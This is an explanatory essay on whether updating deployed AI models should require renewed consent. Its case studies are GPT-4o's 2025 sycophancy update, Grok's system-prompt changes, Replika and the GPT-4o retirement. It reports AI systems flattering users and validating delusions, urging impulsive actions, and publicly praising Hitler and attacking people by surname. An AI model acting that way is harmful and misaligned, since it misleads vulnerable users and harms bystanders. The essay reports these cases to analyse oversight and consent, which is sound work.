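# Should updating a deployed AI model require renewed consent from the people it affects?

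## What changes when a deployed model is updated, and who could be asked

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, for example in a chatbot, a hospital's triage software or a program that ranks job applicants. The provider is the company that makes and serves the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or workplace.

After releasing a model, providers continue to fix faults, cut costs, tighten safety rules and adjust tone, and they eventually retire it in favour of another version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log for ChatGPT, list at least five changes to the tone or style of its everyday "Instant" models between January and May 2026. The entries announce the changes without inviting users to accept or decline them, though one mentions a menu for choosing a different tone.

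Renewed consent is a new, informed agreement sought because what people first agreed to has changed. Whether an update to an AI model should require it depends on what the update changes and whom it affects.

### The parts that can change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible changes into three layers.

The model layer consists of the weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to text. A provider can train the weights further, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one and serve the smaller one instead. It can also store the same weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. This requires no new training, but rounding the weights can change the model's answers.

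The system layer is everything the provider builds around the weights. It includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message, and safety classifiers, which are separate filters that screen requests or answers. Retrieval feeds the model documents or search results. Tools let it run code or act in other software. Routing decides which of several models answers a given message, and a setting limits how long the model may reason before it replies.

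The surface layer concerns the point of access. A model can behave differently in the chatbot than through the API, which other companies' software uses to send it requests. A provider can also switch models mid-conversation.

Changes outside a model's weights can matter a lot. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the products built around the model; the API was unaffected. Engineers had lowered the default reasoning effort. A bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it seem forgetful. A new line in the system prompt also capped most final answers at 100 words. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

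### The same name, a different model

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model's behaviour changing while its name stayed the same. The researchers tested the model that OpenAI served through its API as "gpt-5-chat-latest". A second AI model played a user sliding into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience over 20 turns, and graders marked each reply for harmful behaviour (flattery, reinforcing a delusion) and helpful behaviour (pushing back, suggesting outside help). The researchers compared their results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, using the same 14 opening prompts.

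In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful, and by October the ratio had reversed. The older GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, which makes a measurement fault a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues did not identify the cause. OpenAI's log lists a 3 October update meant to help GPT-5 Instant respond to people in distress, so the reversal may well have come from an announced change. Whatever the cause, a company that had built a support service on that model name in August could have been running a very different service in October without changing its own code.

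"gpt-5-chat-latest" was an alias, a stable model name that the provider can point to different versions over time. A snapshot is a fixed version whose identifier always points to it. OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the documentation page for a similar alias, says the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated", and OpenAI's *Changelog* records one such update on 24 June 2026. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to an alias or a snapshot. The identifier "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which looks just as open-ended, is a snapshot.

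Even a snapshot fixes only part of the system. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a snapshot's identifier never change, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities can, and such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Providers also retire snapshots. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) lists the notice promised as of October 2026 as at least 60 days from Anthropic and six months from OpenAI for generally available models. All of this applies to API customers. People who use a chatbot can at most choose among product names, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was running.

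### Silent updates, regressions and value drift

A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects how it behaves towards users and that the provider does not publicly disclose. An unannounced change to a safety classifier counts, even if the model's weights stay the same. Releasing a retrained model with a new version number and published notes does not count, because the provider has disclosed the change.

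The definition sets no deadline for disclosure, which leaves some awkward cases. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning on two of its settings. By mistake it also shortened the "Extended" setting, which is meant for questions where depth and accuracy matter most. OpenAI logged both changes in an entry dated 4 February, the day it restored Extended. A duty to give notice of planned changes would not have covered the change to Extended, which users had most reason to mind, because OpenAI did not intend it.

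A behavioural regression is something a model did acceptably before an update and does worse after it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early and much-cited case. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, partly because it had become less responsive to prompts asking it to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over that period.

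Averages can hide regressions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) therefore counts them case by case. A "negative flip" is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is

NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right).

Suppose the old version answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 85. The new version may have gained 15 correct answers and lost 10, which means it gets 12.5% (10/80) of the questions the old version answered correctly wrong. A business that relied on those 10 answers is worse off, even though the overall score rose.

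The same arithmetic applies to a rollback, which returns users to the version in service before an update. A rollback can also harm people, sometimes at least as many as the update did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Under one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

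Value drift is a shift across versions in what a model approves, favours, encourages or refuses. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition drift" for a closely related idea, a change in stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. There is often no answer key for scoring such a shift, and averages can hide it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested two releases of Grok, xAI's chatbot, with the same scripted conversations about abortion. The later release still accommodated conservative users but no longer accommodated liberal ones. Yet the two releases had similar average scores, 5.10 and 4.72, with refusals counted as a neutral 5. An outsider could not tell whether xAI had intended the change.

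These categories overlap. Chen and colleagues also found GPT-4 less willing to answer opinion surveys in June than in March, which is value drift. It is a regression too if one thinks a chatbot should answer such surveys.

Answers can also change when nobody has changed the system. A chatbot with web search will assess a president's decision differently once the news about it has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that chatbots' scores for such decisions, taken 25 days apart, differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average for Gemini and the Claude models. Most of that difference appeared within a day. For Mistral, whose system changed during the study, the figure reached 1.0. Users change too, as new ones bring different questions or existing ones come to expect more. Anthropic at first found the Claude Code complaints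 hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A rule about consent to updates can sensibly cover only changes made by the provider or deployer, but the people affected often cannot tell whether such a change is the cause of what they notice.

### Who is affected

An affected party is anyone whose interests an update helps or harms. Suppose a provider retrains a general-purpose model to speak more bluntly and to give people the benefit of the doubt less readily.

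A chatbot user notices an update within a day or two. The user entered a contract with the provider by accepting the terms of service at sign-up, and the provider can message the user's account.

A company that builds on the model through the API also has a contract, and usually has more options. It can stay on a snapshot of the old version for a while and test the new one before switching. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that such companies write down what the model must do, test each area of risk separately and refuse any update that falls short. In a small trial with 25 prompts, they saw one Claude model write JavaScript where the task called for Python. A database function from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and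 fail in another, so chance could explain these results.

If an employer uses the model to summarise staff performance, somebody might miss a promotion because of the blunter version. The employee's contract is with the employer, and they may not know which model wrote the summary, let alone that it changed in the spring.

A patient deals with a hospital, the hospital buys software from a vendor, and the vendor may rent the model from its provider. If a new version of the model gives less weight to reports of pain, the patient has no agreement with the provider that updated it.

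The last group is the people the model writes about, such as a prospective tenant whose application a landlord pastes into a chatbot. They may have no contract with anyone in the chain and no account that could receive a notice.

Contracts are a poor guide to who should have a say. The company building on the model is best able to protect itself, while the employee and the patient may have more at stake and no direct claim on the provider.

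### From notice to consent

There are several ways to involve these people, and they run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Notice. The provider or deployer tells people about the change. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported complaints that its replacement was inferior. Users had a date, and no power to refuse.
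2. Notice with a right to leave. People can cancel without penalty before the change takes effect, ideally taking their data with them.
3. The choice to keep the old version. Snapshots give API customers this for a time. ChatGPT's paying users have had something similar: in May 2026 OpenAI gave them 90 more days with one older model and 30 with another.
4. Authorisation by a regulator. A public body examines the change on behalf of people who could not assess it themselves.
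5. Collective consent. A representative body, such as a works council elected by a company's staff, agrees or refuses for everyone it represents.
6. Individual consent. Each affected person says yes or no.

The arrangements are ordered by how much say they give the affected people, not by how well they protect them. A regulator can demand test data that few patients could interpret and can stop a bad update for everyone, while one person's refusal may change nothing for anyone else.

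Deemed consent is agreement that a company infers from silence or continued use after notice of a change. Despite the name, it belongs on the second rung at best, because people can refuse only by no longer using the product.

Medical ethics and data-protection law set broadly similar conditions for full consent, and model updates make each of them harder to meet. The person needs to be told what will change, but Anthropic could not have warned anyone about the effect of its 100-word limit because its own tests had not yet found it. The person also has to understand the information, and a reader can learn little from a note promising better "response style and quality", as OpenAI described one update. The person must be free to refuse, which is doubtful for an employee whose manager is asking or a patient with only one hospital in reach. Finally, the agreement needs a defined scope. Someone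 who accepts "improvements from time to time" has not agreed to anything in particular, and it is hard to say which later change would go beyond the agreement. Much of the moral case for asking again rests on this lack of scope.

Requiring consent for every change would delay fixes as well as harmful changes. The GPT-5 reversal of autumn 2025, for example, made the model safer for people experiencing delusions, some of whom might have refused the change.

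Rules on changing a product, a workplace or a course of treatment settle these matters in very different ways. Four questions make them comparable:

- What triggers the rule? It might be any change at all, a change to a listed component, or a measured effect on behaviour. A rule that looks only at weights would miss a new system prompt.
- Who decides? The provider may judge for itself whether a change is big enough to count, or the decision may lie with a deployer, a regulator, a representative body or the person affected.
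- What are they told? A version number, a summary of what is new and a set of before-and-after test results support very different decisions.
- What happens if the answer is no? The provider might keep the old version running for those who refuse, cut them off, or withdraw the update for everyone. If it may go ahead regardless, the people it asked have received notice and nothing more.

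## Two updates that shifted a model's values, GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok in July 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached all users. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the code behind Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X, and for part of the next day Grok praised Hitler. In both cases the company alone decided whether to make the change, what to tell people and when to undo it. Both companies later published explanations, so outsiders know more about these updates than about most.

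### GPT-4o from rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published on 2 May, describes how the company released and withdrew the GPT-4o update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

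The prompt edit was quick, but training had put the problem into the model's weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that prompting cannot easily undo such a tendency, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The problem was sycophancy, or pleasing people at the expense of what is true or good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected users' reports of it. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another said that after an hour's conversation the model insisted they were a messenger from God. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

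The April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused value drift. OpenAI described the same update in its notes as an improvement in science and mathematics, so a rule that covered only losses of ability might well have allowed it.

OpenAI logged the GPT-4o update on 25 April, mentioning better use of memory, stronger problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model "more proactive". The entry did not mention flattery, an effect OpenAI had not intended, so people who read it would have known about the update but not its most important effect.

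### How useful changes combined badly

OpenAI makes such updates by training the model further. It first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal affects how the updated model behaves.

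Staff often test small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. The changes combined in the April update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them.

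OpenAI did not give the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal puts a frank answer 3 points ahead of a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 1.8 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.6 points ahead, and training begins to favour it. Testing each change separately would not reveal the reversal, and neither would asking users about each one separately, since they could sensibly accept all three.

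### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update with offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that staff run without involving users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The update did well on them, but they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, which OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They focused mainly on harm done by malicious users, but also covered answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. A sycophantic model can hurt someone who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

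Expert spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", came closest to catching the sycophancy. Experienced model designers talked with the new version and judged whether it behaved as it should. Some reported that it felt slightly off. According to the postmortem, hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more critical account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate update, known internally as HH, too inclined to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If that is right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before launch, but had no test score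 measuring it to weigh against the favourable scores.

The most persuasive of those scores came from the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave candidate versions to a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to return daily. But OpenAI had used thumbs ratings in both training and testing the update, so a model that had learned to earn approval was likely to do well.

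None of OpenAI's checks before deployment specifically tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of its release process. The measurements were good, but a group of experts was uneasy. OpenAI launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

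### Did the test users consent?

OpenAI did not ask the people in its A/B test of GPT-4o for consent, but their responses were somewhat like votes, and they favored the harmful version. This weakens the case for preventing bad updates by asking users first, because OpenAI could have truthfully said that a sample of the people affected had tried the new model and liked it.

But preferring one answer to another is different from giving informed agreement to a change that has been described to you. Someone who asks about quitting a job and gets two replies can say which is nicer to read. They aren't told that one comes from a model that has become more willing to approve of plans in general, so they can't consider whether they want its advice. They are also judging a single reply, while the harm may take weeks of conversation to develop. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the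 affair, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who enjoys a compliment also cannot accept the risk on behalf of another user who is becoming delusional.

The reaction after launch gives this argument some support. Users began complaining almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. People who could see the pattern across replies judged the model very differently from people rating individual replies. Still, the complainers were self-selected and vocal, so their anger doesn't establish that most users would have refused the update.

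As with Anthropic's 100-word limit, OpenAI did not know the effect that a consent request would have had to describe. It had admitted in its log in August 2024 that it could not say exactly how a new version's responses differed, because measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. To describe the April update properly, OpenAI would have needed a test for sycophancy. If it had run one and seen a bad result, it could have held the update back without consulting anybody. A consent rule would have helped in this case mainly by forcing OpenAI to run that test.

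Consent is more useful when an update's effect is known and people disagree about it. A person can understand that a model flatters them and still want it to. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and experts whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted considered it safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

Refusing an update also means staying with the version before it, which may have the same fault. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. By then the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If people compare each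 version only with the one before, a model can change a great deal through updates that each seem acceptable.

### OpenAI's promises and its record since

In its postmortem, OpenAI made three promises that bear on consent. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It would block launches over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests looked good. And in some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which users who opted in could try a model and give feedback before release.

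OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce updates. On 12 May 2025 it logged a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that only helped the model call its image tool. That November, Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising GPT-5.1's warmer tone. OpenAI also logged several changes of tone in 2026.

OpenAI's model log for June 2025 records that the company withdrew an o4-mini snapshot after less than a week in service, but no earlier entry had announced the snapshot's release. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had already made GPT-5 warmer. The log has no entry for that change, which Asianet Newsable, drawing on a CNBC report, described as made "quietly". OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, and the change took 25 days to appear in the log.

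OpenAI mostly did not provide the explanations of limitations it had promised. Two entries from June 2025 have a section on limitations. One, for an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode, contains a warning that users might occasionally hear sounds resembling adverts or background music. Entries for later changes of tone, up to the summer of 2026, describe improvements but list no comparable drawbacks, so readers still cannot weigh the benefits against the drawbacks.

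OpenAI nevertheless discloses more than most of its competitors. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall scored it 62.2% for disclosure after deployment, against an average of 44.4% for nine providers. Only two of the nine flagged safety-relevant behaviour changes in their notes.

There is less evidence of the alpha phase. No alpha trial appears in OpenAI's log to August 2026, though a small one might not have been logged. Such a trial would be closer to consent than an A/B test, because participants would know they were trying something new and would have chosen to. OpenAI did use public input from what it calls a Collective Alignment process when it revised the Model Spec in September 2025. Participants could influence the rules for model behaviour, which is different from accepting or refusing a particular update.

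Outsiders can hardly check whether behavioural problems now block launches, because a cancelled launch may leave no public trace. OpenAI withdrew the o4-mini snapshot after automated monitoring detected more flagged content, which is evidence that it caught the problem quickly after release, not that it tested more strictly beforehand. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked how OpenAI had told users that the answers they received in April were skewed. Users who had acted on those answers could easily have missed a blog post.

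The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Grok's instructions, altered by an employee and by accident

Grok replies when someone tags its account on X, and both its training and a system prompt shape those replies. In February 2025, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and that xAI reversed it.

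At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began inserting remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, animals and taxes. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, this went on for several hours, and users noticed it. xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI did not disclose who made it.

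xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised tighter review and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Two further changes came close together in July. In the first, over the 4 July holiday weekend, xAI deliberately edited Grok's published prompt to tell it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

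The second update, to Grok, was an accident, by xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that runs before a request reaches the model began adding old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI identified as responsible through experiments. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and a third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Grok therefore echoed the hostility in hostile threads. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to extremism.

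The old instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI wrote that it had noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, though in its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), it credited X's users with helping it identify problems quickly. Late on 11 July, xAI published an apology and an explanation and promised to put the bot's new prompt on GitHub.

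Simon Willison, a software developer who follows such changes closely, found that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone who checked GitHub on 8 July would have read instructions that differed from those Grok was receiving. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison urged xAI to publish prompts automatically whenever it deployed them. Even that would work only if the published text included whatever other code adds before the model receives it.

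xAI's explanation also leaves the deliberate edit in an uncertain position. The company blamed the old instructions, but it later removed the "politically incorrect" permission from the prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two changes on 8 July. They can test what the published prompts do alone, and the New York Times did so by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API with the prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder describes one result. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok would not say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the July prompt it took a position. The newspaper concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right. This was value drift through edits that anyone could read, and readers would still have had to run a test to learn how large the effect was.

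A model's prompt does not show all of its values. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question, although its prompt did not tell it to. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and so looked for the company's (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompt on 15 July and published the change. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually provide.

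By November 2025, xAI and Anthropic were publishing their chatbots' system prompts, while OpenAI and Google were not, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Yet Abraham and Bucknall gave xAI 40.5% for overall disclosure, well below OpenAI's score. Publishing system prompts is therefore weak evidence of how openly a company reports changes to other components.

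### The people Grok wrote about

Many of the people Grok harmed in July had not asked it anything. It publicly attacked people for having Jewish surnames. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges on X, shows that such exposure is common. It found that 79.8% of requests to the bot were replies in existing threads, where other people were already talking. Most answers reach few readers, with a median of 44 views. The July posts were an exception, and screenshots of them remained after the deletions.

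User consent would not have protected the people in those posts. Some users had been goading Grok into writing the posts, and after the fix some demanded "MechaHitler" back, as Engadget reported. With GPT-4o, the person who liked the flattery was usually also the one at risk, whereas a Grok user who accepted a blunter, more "politically incorrect" model would have been accepting risks on behalf of strangers.

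xAI had no chance to ask for consent to the two worst changes. In May an employee bypassed review, and in July xAI did not realise that it was bringing back old instructions. It could have asked beforehand only about the edit it made over the July weekend. The people with most reason to object to that edit were those Grok might write about, and somebody other than Grok's users would have had to speak for them.

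## Replacing a model people depend on, from Replika to GPT-4o

Users of the companion app Replika in 2023, and of GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026, knew which version they wanted and objected when the company took it away. The protests led each company to restore the old version for some users, though OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again six months later.

### Replika drops erotic role-play, February 2023

Replika, made by the company Luka, is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, and paying subscribers could use it for erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luka then tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, without alerting users. Companions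 that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion.

The regulator was acting on behalf of children and Italians. Its order did not cover adults in other countries, but they then lost a feature they had paid for, and nobody asked for their consent.

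To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to label their mood. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. Because total posting also rose, the negative share is the better measure, and it increased by about 11 percentage points. That share barely moved over the same weeks of 2022 and fell around another Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the increase.

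Posts containing phrases linked to mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The phrase-matching was crude, and when the researchers read 100 posts about serious effects such as depression, only 34 explicitly described the writer's struggles, and 24 linked those struggles to losing their Replika. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The researchers also surveyed 120 users from Replika's official communities. On a 100-point scale, these users expected to mourn their companion more (64) than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). People who join such communities are probably more devoted than the average user.

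Reddit posts cannot show what would have helped, so De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each user imagined an update and rated, again out of 100, how much they would mourn the original companion.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced the sense of loss by about a quarter. But among people whose companion had not changed, the offer doubled the sense of loss, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. Asking people about trivial updates may therefore do some harm. In another experiment, participants imagined an update that only improved the companion's command of language, and even that raised mourning slightly, from 14 to 21. These updates were imagined, so reactions to real ones could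 be weaker or stronger.

### GPT-4o goes and comes back, August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Each account lost GPT-4o and seven other models when it received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. API customers kept the old models.

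The new system also used a router that automatically chose which variant of GPT-5 answered each request. Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router for the poor reception.

Sam Altman gave in within a day, writing on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for people on the free plan. Altman added that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model.

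### The routing dispute, September 2025

Paying users could select GPT-4o again, but soon they did not always get it. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

Later that month, users noticed GPT-4o conversations changing character partway through. OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed on 27 September that the company was testing the router. His statement, which Willison reproduced, said the router covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. It switched models for one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported on a user's technical review in which the router was also triggered by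 harmless personal messages and questions about the model's persona. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, nobody could turn the router off. One subscriber complained of "silent overrides".

OpenAI had announced the router, but people could not easily tell when it was affecting them. By October ChatGPT was marking some replies "Used GPT-5". One user complained in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the switch was hard to see in the mobile app.

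Some false alarms are unavoidable when a system looks for something rare. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that 60 messages in 100,000 call for a more careful model, and that a detector catches all 60 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 1,000 of its roughly 1,060 model switches would be mistakes. The 1% error rate is hypothetical, but the example shows how a router meant for emergencies could irritate many people who are not in crisis.

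The people it irritated most had often chosen GPT-4o for emotional conversations, which were the ones OpenAI was now handing to another model.

### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, although they had been promised plenty. Users of the GPT-5 models removed on the same day got about three months' notice, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) noted. Notice periods have continued to vary since then, according to OpenAI's release notes.

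| Model | Announcement | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first removal) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | about 3 months |
| GPT-4o (retirement) | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

OpenAI gave organisations seven more weeks than individuals to adapt. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in their Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that customers tailor to particular tasks.

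### What the protesters wanted

Two studies have analysed posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. One writer who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business".

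Some users thought of their companion as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. EU law gives consumers a right to cancel after some harmful changes to a digital product. Such a right would not help this user, because leaving ChatGPT would not bring Rui back.

Lai also looked at what turned grief into a demand for rights. Among the 31 posts with strong language about coercion, such as "forced", 52% also used the language of rights, consent or fair procedure, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The sample is small, and people who write about being forced are likely to write about rights anyway. Still, the pattern fits the idea that the way the change was made angered people, as well as the change itself.

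Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could fall under two of these reasons.

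Many of the demands went beyond getting the model back. Among posts that made demands, 46% called for OpenAI to disclose and explain its changes, respond to users or take responsibility, while 42% called for access to GPT-4o. About 20% called for users to have more control over which model they used, including the ability to refuse a switch, which comes closest to a demand for renewed consent. Only 1% called for compensation or similar redress.

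These percentages describe a campaign whose members averaged almost ten posts each, so we cannot infer from them what most GPT-4o users thought. Wu's checks on the coding are also unfinished. One person and five AI models have re-coded the reasons given in 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but nobody has yet tested the coding of demands in the same way.

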